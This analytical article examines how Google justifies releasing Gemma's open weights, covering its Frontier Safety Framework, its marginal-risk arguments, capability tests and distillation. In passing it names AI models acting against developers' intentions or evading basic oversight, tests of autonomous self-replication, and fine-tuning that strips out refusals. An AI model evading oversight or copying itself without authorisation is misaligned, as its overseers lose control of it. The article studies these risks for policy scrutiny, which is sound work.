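# Keeping Gemma behind Gemini: how Google justifies releasing open-weight AI models

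## Gemma, Gemini and Google's safety framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes two families of large language models. Google sells access to Gemini, the stronger family, and runs it on its own computers. It gives the smaller Gemma models away as files that anyone can download and keep. The first Gemma models came out in February 2024. Farabet and Lacombe announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* (2026) that Gemma passed one billion downloads in August 2026.

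Gemma has always been less capable than Gemini, and Google has cited the existence of stronger models as one reason that releasing Gemma's weights is safe. This gap is a pattern in Google's releases, but Google appears never to have published a rule requiring it. The closest thing to a written policy is its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out protocols for detecting and handling severe risks from Google's strongest models and does not mention Gemma.

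### What a download contains

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. "31B" in a model's name means that it has about 31 billion of them. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed sequence of steps, and predicts which fragment of a word should come next. It then repeats the process for each following fragment. Training, which is the expensive part, adjusts the weights over and over until the predictions are good. The program that does the arithmetic is short and not secret, and what the model has learned is in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights has the model.

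Gemma's weight files are small enough for ordinary equipment. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the largest current model's weights take up 64 gigabytes of memory, or 19.2 when compressed by storing each number less precisely. The smallest model compresses to 0.8 gigabytes, small enough for a phone.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a proprietary model only through its developer's service. Google mostly calls Gemma "open", but "open-weight" is more exact because Google does not publish Gemma's training data.

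Gemini runs on Google's machines, so Google can inspect a user's requests, block answers, close accounts, and decide who gets access. On 30 September 2026 it restricted its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a limited set of users, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on safeguards that act while the model is answering, on monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and on access for trusted users. All of these depend on users reaching the model through Google. Someone running Gemma offline on a laptop has no account that Google could close, and Google has no log of what the model wrote.

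The owner of a copy can also change it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on one's own examples, so that its weights shift towards a new task. Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, advertises this and gives as examples a Bulgarian-language model from the institute INSAIT and work with Yale University on cancer therapy. But the same process can teach the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Google concedes in its framework that releasing weights "may enable the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model".

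Some users may not need to remove anything. The download page, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, offers the weights in a pre-trained and an instruction-tuned variant. The pre-trained variant has learned to continue text but has not gone through the later stage in which Google trains the model to follow instructions and keep to its content policies. (Google does filter the pre-training data for unsafe material, so this variant is not wholly untouched.)

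Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. If Google finds a flaw in Gemini, it can change the model for every user at once, but releasing a corrected Gemma doesn't change the copies people already have. Google's first Gemma licence partly addressed this problem by requiring users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version (Willison, 2024). Google could claim that users who ignored this clause had breached the licence, but it had no way to update their copies.

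### Four generations of Gemma

Gemma shares methods and parts with Gemini, but each Gemma model has its own weights from its own training run and is not a cut-down copy of Gemini. In the first launch post, *Gemma*, Google described the models as products of the same research and technology as Gemini, sharing "technical and infrastructure components" with it. Google has repeated this vague phrase with small changes ever since. The Gemma 4 report gives a little more detail. Gemma 4 uses the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into fragments) as Gemini, and the team lists a separate pre-training set-up for each model size, with 10,240 of Google's own chips for the 31B model.

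| Generation | Release | Largest size | Licence | Gemini generation whose technology it shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | February 2024 | 7B | Google's own terms of use | None named |
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | 27B | Google's own terms of use | None named |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 27B | Google's own terms of use | Gemini 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026; 12B model added June 2026 | 31B | Apache 2.0 | Gemini 3 |

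The last column follows Google's own descriptions. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemma 3 as 'world's best single-accelerator model'* (2025) links Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.0, and Google's launch post for Gemma 4 links that model to Gemini 3. For the two Gemma generations of 2024, Google referred only to "Gemini", including on its product page from the Gemma 2 period, *Gemma Open Models*. Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 are the likely matches, inferred from which Gemini generations existed at the time.

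The numbering is easy to trip over. Gemma 4 belongs with Gemini 3, and no Gemma generation yet corresponds to Gemini 4.

With Gemma 4, Google replaced its own licence terms with Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The earlier terms allowed organisations of any size to use the models commercially and redistribute them, but The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* describes them as more restrictive. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, alter and pass on the weights, commercially or not, and contains no list of forbidden uses. The change probably makes only a modest difference to safety, because the old terms restrained companies that take legal advice but were unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

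Google added the 12B model on 3 June 2026 (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*). It fills the gap between the phone-sized models and the two large ones, and is meant for consumer laptops with at least 16 gigabytes of memory (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*).

Gemma 4 was still the newest generation of Gemma at the start of December 2026. Google DeepMind's official documentation, *Google Gemma Open Models*, presented it as current in late November, nearly two months after the first users got Gemini 4 Argon. Google has kept releasing specialised versions of Gemma in the meantime. The latest, CellGemma, predicts how cells respond to drugs and is also built on Gemma 4, as Razzaq (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*.

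Google reported over 100 million Gemma downloads in March 2025. When it launched Gemma 4, it reported over 400 million, along with more than 100,000 variants made by other people. The download count then more than doubled in under five months. These figures don't show how many people have the files, since one developer may account for many downloads. Still, no one could now recall all the copies.

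### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google published version 3.1, the current edition of the framework, on 17 April 2026. It is the fourth edition since May 2024 and was still the newest in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Google released the first four Gemma 4 models about two weeks before version 3.1, while version 3.0 was in force, and the 12B model after version 3.1.

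Google sorts severe risks into four domains. Three concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a persuasive model to change beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. The fourth, which combines machine learning research with misalignment, covers models that speed up AI development, or act against their developers' intentions, to the point where society becomes less able to manage AI.

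Within each domain, Google defines one or more critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added protection. A model reaches the weapons level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to produce additional expected harm "at severe scale". The cyber level is defined similarly. The manipulation level, which Google labels exploratory, applies to a model that can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings. AI research has two levels. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate, and the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

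None of these definitions contains a test score, so whether a model has reached a critical level depends heavily on how Google's staff interpret the evidence. According to a footnote, Google measures the extra help a model gives against a world without generative AI. A model can therefore reach a critical level even if several competitors' models reached it first.

Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds that mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. There are two so far, one for weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness, which is roughly a model's ability to work out the circumstances it is running in and get around basic oversight.

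Google tests a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company, with an exception for small, low-risk trials. An alert threshold is a test result set somewhat below a critical capability level. A model that crosses it may reach the critical level before the next full round of testing. Google then analyses how close the model is, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan may be to move the threshold, if Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable.

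Otherwise, Google's response consists of security mitigations and deployment mitigations. Security mitigations protect the weights from theft and tampering. Google rates them on a scale from the research institute RAND and recommends Security Level 2+ for the three misuse domains. Level 2+ can include background checks, dedicated teams watching for insiders, and round-the-clock incident response. For the two AI research levels, Google recommends Security Levels 3 and 4. Deployment mitigations safeguard the model in use by training it to refuse, monitoring what people do with it, patching jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the refusals), verifying users and suspending accounts. For a model at a critical level, Google also requires a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

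### The wording on released weights

Both responses fit a model that stays on Google's servers. Guarding weights against theft is pointless once Google has published them. Of the deployment safeguards just listed, only the refusal training is part of the downloaded model, and anyone who has the model can undo it. The framework has no separate chapter on open-weight models and addresses deliberate release only in a single clause, which appears four times.

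The clause is part of the rules for accepting risk. Google will accept the risk of releasing a model that has reached a critical or tracked level for misuse if deployment mitigations have brought the remaining risk to an acceptable level and the security of the weights is good enough. Google can satisfy the security condition by meeting the recommended level, or by judging either that the existing protection is adequate or that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The same words appear in the rules for AI research and misalignment, and again as a possible reason to adjust the recommended security levels.

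So the framework does not prohibit Google from publishing the weights of a model that has reached a critical capability level, even the highest one. But the clause waives only the security condition. On a natural reading, the deployment condition still applies, and it would be hard for an open-weight model to meet through safeguards alone. For misuse risks, however, Google also allows itself to consider which other models are publicly available. If they are similarly capable and have few protections, it reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. This is in some tension with the footnote about a world without generative AI, because Google judges whether a model is dangerous against that fixed baseline but decides whether to release it partly by comparing it with other available models.

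Google does not explain how it would weigh benefits against risks in such a case, or promise to publish its reasoning. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a mostly favourable outside analysis of the update, criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

If a model falls below every capability level in the framework, Google deems the risk acceptable for "further development and deployment", whether the model is a hosted service or a public download. Google doesn't set a lower threshold for open weights, even though nobody can recall them once they are released. It does say that its tests should account for the tools and extra computing power that others are likely to add to a model. The phrase "other augmentations" might include fine-tuning by strangers, but the framework never mentions it.

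It is unclear whether the framework applies to Gemma. The framework covers frontier models, which Google defines as those whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". A Gemma model far enough behind Gemini therefore falls outside the definition, regardless of how it compares with other companies' models or with a fixed standard of danger. For models outside the definition, Google says only that it "may" run a lighter check to see whether a full assessment is necessary.

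The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* mentions the framework once. The Gemma Team writes that it balances development speed with targeted safety testing while upholding the framework's commitments, and cites the 2024 announcement of the first edition. The report gives no result for Gemma 4 against any critical capability level.

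## What Google has said about why Gemma is safe to release

Google has explained its thinking in a blog post from the day Gemma launched, a few sentences of each Gemma technical report, and interviews with Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. At launch, it gave two quite different reasons for thinking Gemma was safe to release. By Gemma 4, it had changed one and dropped the other.

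### A higher bar for open models

In Google's launch-day post, *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), Anne Bertucio of Google's open source office and Helen King of Google DeepMind wrote that Google had held Gemma to "a higher bar for evaluating risk of abuse or harm" than its proprietary models, because fewer mitigations exist for open ones. Once people have downloaded Gemma, Google can't use filters or account bans to prevent misuse, so the model itself has to be less dangerous to begin with. This argument does not depend on whether other companies have released models.

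Bertucio and King also said that a model, open or proprietary, can be released only if its benefits are significant and the risks of misuse are low or can be mitigated. They said Google's tests had covered areas including cybersecurity, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself to other machines and keep running there).

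They did not say how much higher the bar was, or what result would have stopped the release. The safety results in the first Gemma technical report are mostly scores on public benchmarks for toxic language, social bias and truthfulness, along with a comparison in which people judged Gemma's answers against those of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model of similar size. An outsider could not tell from these results how Gemma did on weapons or hacking.

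Google acknowledged in that report that it could not prevent bad actors from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes, that the harms of open models were "not yet well defined", and that no established framework existed for evaluating them. It is hard to see how anyone could set a high bar very precisely under those conditions. Google added that as models improved, it might try extended testing, staggered releases or other ways of giving access. It has still released every later generation of Gemma as a full public download.

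### The comparison with other models

Google closed its assessment of the first Gemma models by saying it expected the release to have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio", given the larger systems that people could already use. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. It differs from applying a higher bar, which requires Google to judge how dangerous Gemma itself is. If Google considers only marginal risk, a fairly dangerous model can pass as long as people can already get an equally dangerous one elsewhere.

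*Gemma 2* (2024) and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) repeat this argument with altered wording. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* omits it. That report came out in July 2026, about three months after the first Gemma 4 models.

| Generation and date of report | Other models Google pointed to | Expected effect on overall risk | How Google weighed the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, February 2024 | "larger systems accessible within the existing ecosystem" | Negligible | Confident that the benefit outweighs the risks |
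| Gemma 2, August 2024 | "larger and more powerful open models" | Negligible | Confident of a net positive impact |
| Gemma 3, March 2025 | "larger powerful open models" | Negligible | Will release only if benefits "significantly outweigh" foreseeable risks |
| Gemma 4, July 2026 | None | No estimate | Same test as for Gemma 3 |

The wording for the first Gemma models covers any system people could access, which would include Gemini and other hosted models. That comparison is weak because someone who wants a hosted model's help with a crime has to get past its filters and risk losing their account, and Google acknowledged in the same report that it had no such layer of defence for Gemma. The team compared Gemma 2 only with open models. This is fairer, since someone who downloads a rival's weights is as free of supervision as someone who downloads Gemma's.

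The team also published much more evidence about Gemma 2. In one set of tests, the model had to break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Gemma 2 27B solved 34 of the 76 easier challenges, compared with 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 28 for the older Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It solved one of 13 harder challenges that Google had built, and none of 13 based on the training site Hack the Box, where both Gemini models also scored zero. Of ten tasks related to autonomous replication, it finished none, though it completed 22 of the 45 intermediate steps. Google also judged Gemma 2's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards to be low.

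These results support the release better than the sentence about other models does. Installing a Bitcoin wallet was the easiest of the replication tasks, and a model that can't do it unaided is unlikely to spread by itself across the internet, regardless of which other models people could download in 2024.

Google changed the wording again for Gemma 3, from "larger and more powerful open models" to "larger powerful open models", so it was no longer saying that the other models were stronger than its own. The team also tested less. It again rated the model's knowledge of weapons as low, and it reported no new results on hacking or replication. It explained that, as a rule of thumb, thoroughly testing a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones, and that it would save in-depth tests for models that might carry a heightened risk.

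The Gemma 4 report omits the sentence about negligible risk without comment. It also omits Google's acknowledgment, made in each of the first three reports, that releasing weights is irreversible. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports had also said that Google had yet to receive any report of malicious use, and that statement is gone too. It was never strong evidence, because Google cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers.

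The team now writes that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". This sounds weaker than Google's 2024 claim that it set a higher bar for Gemma than for its proprietary models. The two statements could both be true if Google gives Gemma the same tests as Gemini and requires better results, but the team does not say that it does. The findings it describes concern content safety. Testing the models without safety filters, it reports few violations of Google's policies and large improvements over Gemma 3. It gives no scores for hacking, replication or knowledge of weapons.

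Google still weighs the benefits of releasing Gemma against the risks. On paper, its test is slightly stricter than the open-release clause in the Frontier Safety Framework, which requires only that the benefits outweigh the risks. It is looser in one respect than the condition Bertucio and King described in 2024, which required the risk of misuse to be low or possible to mitigate. Under the current test, a very large benefit could justify a high risk. Google has not published such a calculation for any generation of Gemma, so outsiders cannot tell whether the difference has ever mattered.

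### What Hassabis has said

Hassabis has spoken about open release more freely than Google has written about it. His remarks are not policy, but they are useful evidence of how Google's leaders were thinking.

In *Demis Hassabis — Scaling, superhuman AIs, AlphaZero atop LLMs, AlphaFold*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel from February 2024, the month Gemma launched, Hassabis described Google DeepMind as "huge proponents of open source and open science" and named scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. General-purpose models worried him more. He asked how supporters of open source would stop criminals or hostile states from using such a model for harm, and said he had not heard a compelling answer from people who wanted to open everything. He thought there had to be some balance but did not say what it should be.

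Patel also asked Hassabis what he would do if tests showed that an upcoming model could help an untrained person build a pandemic-class bioweapon. Hassabis said Google would generally have to fix the problem before deploying the model, perhaps with different guardrails, more training on human feedback, or the removal of some training data. For an open-weight model, removing the data is probably the only one of these fixes that would still work well after release, because users can undo the other two.

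Hassabis came closest to describing a rule six months later, in the podcast episode *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (Fry, 2024), published on 14 August 2024. He told the host, the mathematician Hannah Fry, that openness is almost always good, except for dual-use technology, which people can use for both good and harm. He counted artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental tasks, as dual-use. He said a developer can shut off a proprietary model when someone abuses it but cannot pull back an open one, and he called open release a "one-way door". He suggested that laboratories might open only models that are about a year behind the frontier, and indicated that Google DeepMind was already doing roughly this with Gemma.

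This is probably the main source of the idea that Google deliberately keeps Gemma a fixed distance behind. But Hassabis raised a one-year gap as a possibility, and neither the Frontier Safety Framework nor any of the four Gemma reports mentions one. He also didn't specify whether he meant a year behind Google's own best model or a year behind the best in the industry. Those can be quite different dates, and only the first concerns Gemini. How much a one-year delay improves safety also depends on what people do during that year.

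Hassabis also told Fry that open release was fine in 2024 but would become dangerous in two to four years, or once systems were more agentic, meaning better able to carry out tasks by themselves. The first two years ended in August 2026, and Gemma has become far more agentic. On a benchmark in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* that has models handle simulated retail customer-service requests using software tools, the score rose from 6.6 for Gemma 3 27B to 86.4 for Gemma 4 31B. The conditions Hassabis gave for reconsidering open release have therefore started to be met, though the score doesn't show that Gemma 4 is dangerous, since changing a customer's order is very different from running a cyber attack.

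He has continued to describe Google as a supporter of openness in much the same words. He called it a "huge proponent of open science and open source" in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He said nearly the same to Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator, in a conversation that Toby's Guide's *Demis Hassabis* (2026) dates to 29 April 2026. Gemma 4 was out by then, and Tan asked him about it.

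In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis gave Tan mostly practical reasons for releasing Gemma. He said that Chinese developers were leading in open models, and he thought it important that Western ones exist too. He also said that nobody has enough spare computing power to build two frontier models at full size. Google wants small models for Android phones, glasses and robots, and he argued that it might as well make them fully open because they are "vulnerable anyway" once they are on the devices. His answer about Gemma didn't mention a year's delay or the bad actors he had worried about in 2024.

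The remark about vulnerability is an argument about marginal risk, which the Gemma reports do not make. When a model runs on a phone, its weights are stored there, and a skilled person may be able to copy them and post them online. If Google is going to ship the model on millions of phones anyway, publishing the weights reveals little that it could have kept secret. This is reasonable for the models it applies to, but Hassabis was talking about models at the "nano size level". Gemma 4 31B is far too large for an ordinary phone, and Google could have kept it on its own servers. The argument also does not show that small models are harmless. If one turned out to be dangerous, Google would have a reason to keep it off phones as well.

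### Three claims that are easy to confuse

In these statements, Google makes three claims about Gemma and stronger models: Gemma is less capable than Gemini, comparable open models already exist, and tests of a stronger model cover a weaker one. The claims are easy to confuse because the reassurance in each is based on a model at least as capable as Gemma. But they need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

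The gap with Gemini is the safety argument that Google has put in writing the least. The team doesn't say in any of the four reports that Gemma is safe to release because Gemini is better. The first report's phrase about "larger systems" could include Gemini, and Hassabis's remark about being a year behind the frontier could mean a year behind Gemini, but both are broader than that.

The gap is also no evidence of whether comparable open models exist, because Gemini is closed. Suppose Google released a Gemma model one year behind Gemini when no other company published weights. Gemma would be the most capable model that anyone could download, modify and run without supervision, so the release could add a great deal of risk. If Google instead published a model as good as Gemini a month after a rival had published an equally good one, there would be no gap, but the release might add very little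 risk.

Something close to the first case happened with Gemma 3. Its technical report includes ratings from Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. In March 2025 Gemma 3 27B had a preliminary rating of 1338, 46 points behind the highest-rated Gemini model. Only one open model rated higher, DeepSeek-R1, at 1363. So Gemma was clearly behind Gemini but close to the top of the open models. By June 2026 this had changed, and the table in the Gemma 4 report lists seven open entries above Gemma 4 31B. These ratings measure which answers people prefer in conversation and are a poor guide to danger, but they show that comparing Gemma with Gemini and comparing it with other open models can give different results.

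Gemini's existence does reduce the marginal risk of releasing Gemma in one way. Some harmful requests look innocent, and a person who can get Gemini to answer one gains little by asking a weaker model. But Gemini can't replace a downloaded model for requests that it refuses or that would get an account closed, and those requests matter most for open weights. Google's argument therefore became stronger when it changed the comparison from "larger systems" in general to open models, and Google can't cite Gemini instead if those open models turn out not to be comparable.

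The claim about testing concerns what Google knows about Gemma, so other companies' releases are irrelevant to it. The existence of ten similar open models may mean that Gemma adds little risk, but it doesn't show whether Gemma can help someone build a weapon. The gap with Gemini does matter here, because if Gemini lacks a dangerous ability and Gemma is weaker at everything relevant, Gemma should lack it too. But a model can be weaker overall without being weaker at a particular skill. For *Gemma 2*, the Gemma Team tested whether models could persuade people to click a suspicious link, look up a researcher's email address or run unknown code, and found no significant difference between Gemma 2 and the Gemini models. Gemini's result also has to be about what the model can do. If Google cleared Gemini because filters and account bans kept its abilities in check, the result doesn't apply to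 Gemma, which people can run without them.

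## What keeps Gemma less capable than Gemini

Gemma is weaker than Gemini mainly because it is smaller. A model with more parameters can store more of what it learns, and usually does more calculation for each word it writes. Google does not publish the sizes of its main Gemini models, but Fortune (2024) judged that the first Gemma models, which had at most 7 billion parameters, were probably much smaller than Gemini Pro and Gemini Ultra. The largest Gemma grew only from 27 billion to 31 billion parameters between March 2025 and April 2026.

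Being small hurts some abilities more than others. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists scores of 10.0 for Gemma 3 27B and 44.3 for Gemini 2.0 Pro on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the two models were within three points. Apparently, a small model can learn to do the mathematics but has less room for obscure facts. Search partly makes up for this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemma 4 31B scores 19.5 unaided and 26.5 with search.

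### How much memory a model needs

Computers normally store each weight in two bytes, so 31 billion weights take up about 62 gigabytes (Google's figure for the 31B model is 64). Most graphics cards for home computers have 24 gigabytes or less. VentureBeat suggests an Nvidia H100 (a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes) or a professional workstation card for running the model at full precision.

Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding each weight to one of a few values. With 16 possible values, each weight takes four bits, or half a byte, so 31 billion weights take 15.5 gigabytes. The format Google uses also stores a scaling factor for each block of weights, which adds to the total, and the finished model takes 19.2 gigabytes. Rounding makes a model slightly worse, so Google trains it a little longer to compensate, typically for 5,000 steps for Gemma 3.

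The quantised 31B model fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. A conversation of about 32,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) needs another 1.1 gigabytes. According to Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, a 24-gigabyte card was also enough for Gemma 3 27B. But a Gemma with 62 billion parameters would need about 38 gigabytes even after quantisation, so users would have to buy a second card or a much more expensive one.

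A mixture-of-experts model partly avoids this problem by using only a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Gemma 4 includes one with 26 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time. In *Google releases Gemma 4 open models*, a Hacker News thread started by jeffmcjunkin, a user with a 24-gigabyte card reported about 150 tokens per second from this model and about 5 from the 31B. The design reduces calculation, but the computer still has to store all the experts, as Raschka notes in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*.

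A company can still release a bigger open-weight model. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they would take up 3.2 terabytes, the memory of 40 H100 cards. Google has chosen to build Gemma for people with much less equipment.

### How distillation works

Google partly makes up for Gemma's small size with distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. It distilled the two smaller Gemma 2 models but not the 27B. For Gemma 3, it used distillation at every size.

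In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the only feedback is which token actually came next. If the text is "She poured the tea into a cup", training treats "cup" as correct and "mug" as just as wrong as "bicycle". A good teacher model gives "mug" a fairly high probability and "bicycle" almost none, so a student model trained to match those probabilities learns more from the same sentence.

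The Gemma 3 team describes the procedure briefly:

1. At each position in the text, the teacher assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, which has about 262,000 entries.
2. The training program draws a sample of 256 tokens, favouring those the teacher considers likely.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the sampled ones so that they add up to 1. This step is called renormalising.
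4. It compares the student's probabilities with these targets using a measure called cross-entropy, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

The cross-entropy is −Σ p ln q, where p is the target for a token, q is the student's probability for it, and the sum runs over the sampled tokens. The invented example below uses a sample of three words instead of 256.

| Next word | Teacher | Target after rescaling | Student before update | Student after update |
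|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| mug | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| pot | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| all others | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The three sampled words have a combined probability of 0.80, so dividing each by 0.80 gives the targets. Before the update, the loss is −(0.625 ln 0.40 + 0.25 ln 0.10 + 0.125 ln 0.10), or about 1.44. Afterwards it is about 1.06. The lowest possible value is about 0.90, which the student would reach by matching the targets exactly. (The team does not specify whether it also rescales the student's probabilities. The example assumes that it doesn't.)

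Studies before Gemma 3 often found that small models learn more from a smaller teacher. The Gemma 3 team trained the same student with a small teacher and a large one, for different lengths of time, and measured how well it predicted text. The student did better with the small teacher in short training runs, but with the large teacher in longer ones. Gemma's training runs are very long (14 trillion tokens for Gemma 3 27B), so Gemma probably benefits from a strong teacher.

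Progress on Google's large models can therefore improve Gemma without making it bigger. The need for a good teacher to copy may also be one reason Gemma comes later. The team doesn't name the teacher used in pre-training, and describes the one used in the later instruction training only as a "large IT teacher" (IT means instruction-tuned). A Gemini model is the obvious candidate for both, but that is an inference.

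It is less clear how much distillation contributed to Gemma 4's improvement. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* never mentions distillation or a teacher model. It states only that pre-training and instruction training were similar to those for Gemma 3, so Google probably used distillation again.

### More ability from the same memory

The largest Gemma model grew by about 15 per cent between the third and fourth generations, while its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, nearly doubled from 42.4 to 84.3.

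The team also writes that Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model, roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. This is a fair summary, but the individual results are mixed. E2B scores higher on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition (37.5 against 20.8) and the programming test LiveCodeBench (44.0 against 29.1), but lower on MMLU Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge (60.0 against 67.6). The lower score fits the idea that small models have less room for facts.

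The size comparison also overstates the reduction. The "E" in E2B stands for "effective", and the model has 2.3 billion effective parameters but about 5 billion in total. The rest are in lookup tables that take up storage but need little calculation. The total is nearly a fifth of Gemma 3 27B's. That is still a big reduction for 13 months, and enough to move roughly the same level of performance from a desktop graphics card to a phone.

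Some of the gain comes from a new thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each token of reasoning requires another pass through the same weights, so a model that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer does roughly eleven times as much calculation as it would for the answer alone. Gemma 3 had no such mode, so most of the published comparisons combine the effects of better training and longer reasoning.

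The team ran one set of tests on both generations with thinking turned off, which separates its effect from other improvements. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in a long text, Gemma 4 31B scored 96.4 at the longest setting and Gemma 3 27B scored 66.0, so the large model improved for reasons other than thinking. But on GraphWalks, where a model has to trace connections through a long list, E2B scored 4.1 and Gemma 3 27B scored 32.8.

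Limiting Gemma's size therefore doesn't cap its abilities at a fixed level. Gemma stays behind Gemini only if Gemini improves quickly enough or Google is slow to pass its methods on to Gemma. There is some evidence that Google is slow. A ranking of chat models in the Gemma 3 report includes an experimental thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled 01-21, apparently for 21 January 2025. Gemma got its thinking mode in April 2026, more than 14 months later. Lack of memory can't explain much of that delay, because thinking needs no extra weights, although long reasoning is slow on weak hardware. The simplest explanation is that Gemma 3 was nearly finished in January 2025 and its successor took another year.

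### Why Google keeps Gemma small

Google explains Gemma's sizes in terms of hardware. The Gemma 3 team wrote that it had designed the sizes to run on standard hardware, and Google's *Introducing Gemma 3* invited developers to choose a size that suited their machine. Omar Sanseviero of Google DeepMind also focused on hardware when he presented the models at a 2026 conference, where one slide paired each model's Arena score with the number of data-centre cards needed to load it (AI Engineer, 2026).

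Google also wants small models for its own products, as Hassabis told Tan. One example is Gemini Nano, the version of Gemini that runs on phones. Gonzalez and Shivanna (2025) said in *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* that Google designed the architecture of Gemma 3n, a mobile version of Gemma, partly to advance Gemini Nano. Google would have to do much of this work even if it never released any weights.

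Small models also attract more developers. Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* describes about 30 billion parameters as the default size for testing whether an open model is valuable in a particular business, because a model of that size is cheap to run and practical to retrain. A model that needed a rack of servers would have fewer users, however good it was.

Google may also want to protect sales of Gemini, though it does not mention this motive. Sloan (2026), in *The milestone of Gemma 4*, tested models on reading handwriting and found that Gemma 4 31B did as well as Gemini 3 Flash, which Google charges developers to use. A customer with that task could stop paying for Gemini, and a larger Gemma would probably give more customers the same option. But Google doesn't lose all the revenue when someone switches, since it also rents out computers for running Gemma.

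The safety reason for keeping Gemma small is that a small model is likely to be less dangerous, which matters more when nobody can recall it. But neither the Gemma 3 report nor the Gemma 4 report gives safety as a reason for the choice of sizes. When asked about larger versions in the Hacker News thread, someone who said they worked on the Gemma team described the decision as a mix of how good the team can make the models and "how good they need to be to make all of you super excited". This was one person's informal remark, and it didn't mention safety either.

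The size limit therefore looks like a product decision, and the capability lag looks largely like a side effect. Google may also have considered safety without saying so. Since both product and safety motives favour a small Gemma, it isn't possible to tell from the released models how much each one mattered. A finished model that Google decided not to release would be more informative.

### The missing 124-billion-parameter model

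A larger Gemma model may exist. When Gemma 4 came out in April 2026, Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior AI researchers, reportedly mentioned a mixture-of-experts version with 124 billion parameters in a post on X. The Reddit user cgs019283, in *Will Gemma 4 124B MoE open as well?*, noted that Dean later deleted the figure. Interconnects described a model of over 100 billion parameters as rumoured but not yet released, and VentureBeat reported that Google had hinted at further sizes. Google has since added only one general-purpose size, the 12B, and its Gemma page listed nothing larger than the released models in November 2026.

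A user on Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files, goes further. The user alleges that Google's publicity staff called the number a typing error, and argues that the released 26B model must be a cut-down version of the missing one because 26 billion parameters are too few to divide among 128 experts. This argument is weak, because a developer can use many small experts, and VentureBeat describes Google's design as a deliberate way to reduce running costs. Dean's reported post is better evidence that a larger model existed, though it doesn't show that Google had finished it.

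Hardware alone would not have ruled out a release. A 124B model compressed as much as the 31B would take up about 77 gigabytes. That is too much for an ordinary laptop, but some desktop machines have 128 gigabytes of memory. In the Hacker News thread, one user asked for a 120B model, and another thought close to 200 billion parameters would be ideal for machines with 128 gigabytes. OpenAI had already released an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters.

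The Reddit user guessed that Google had held the model back for a commercial reason, because it beat Gemini 3 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper paid models. The post includes no evidence for this, and the model could equally have been disappointing or unfinished. No public test result or statement from Google suggests that it was too dangerous to release.

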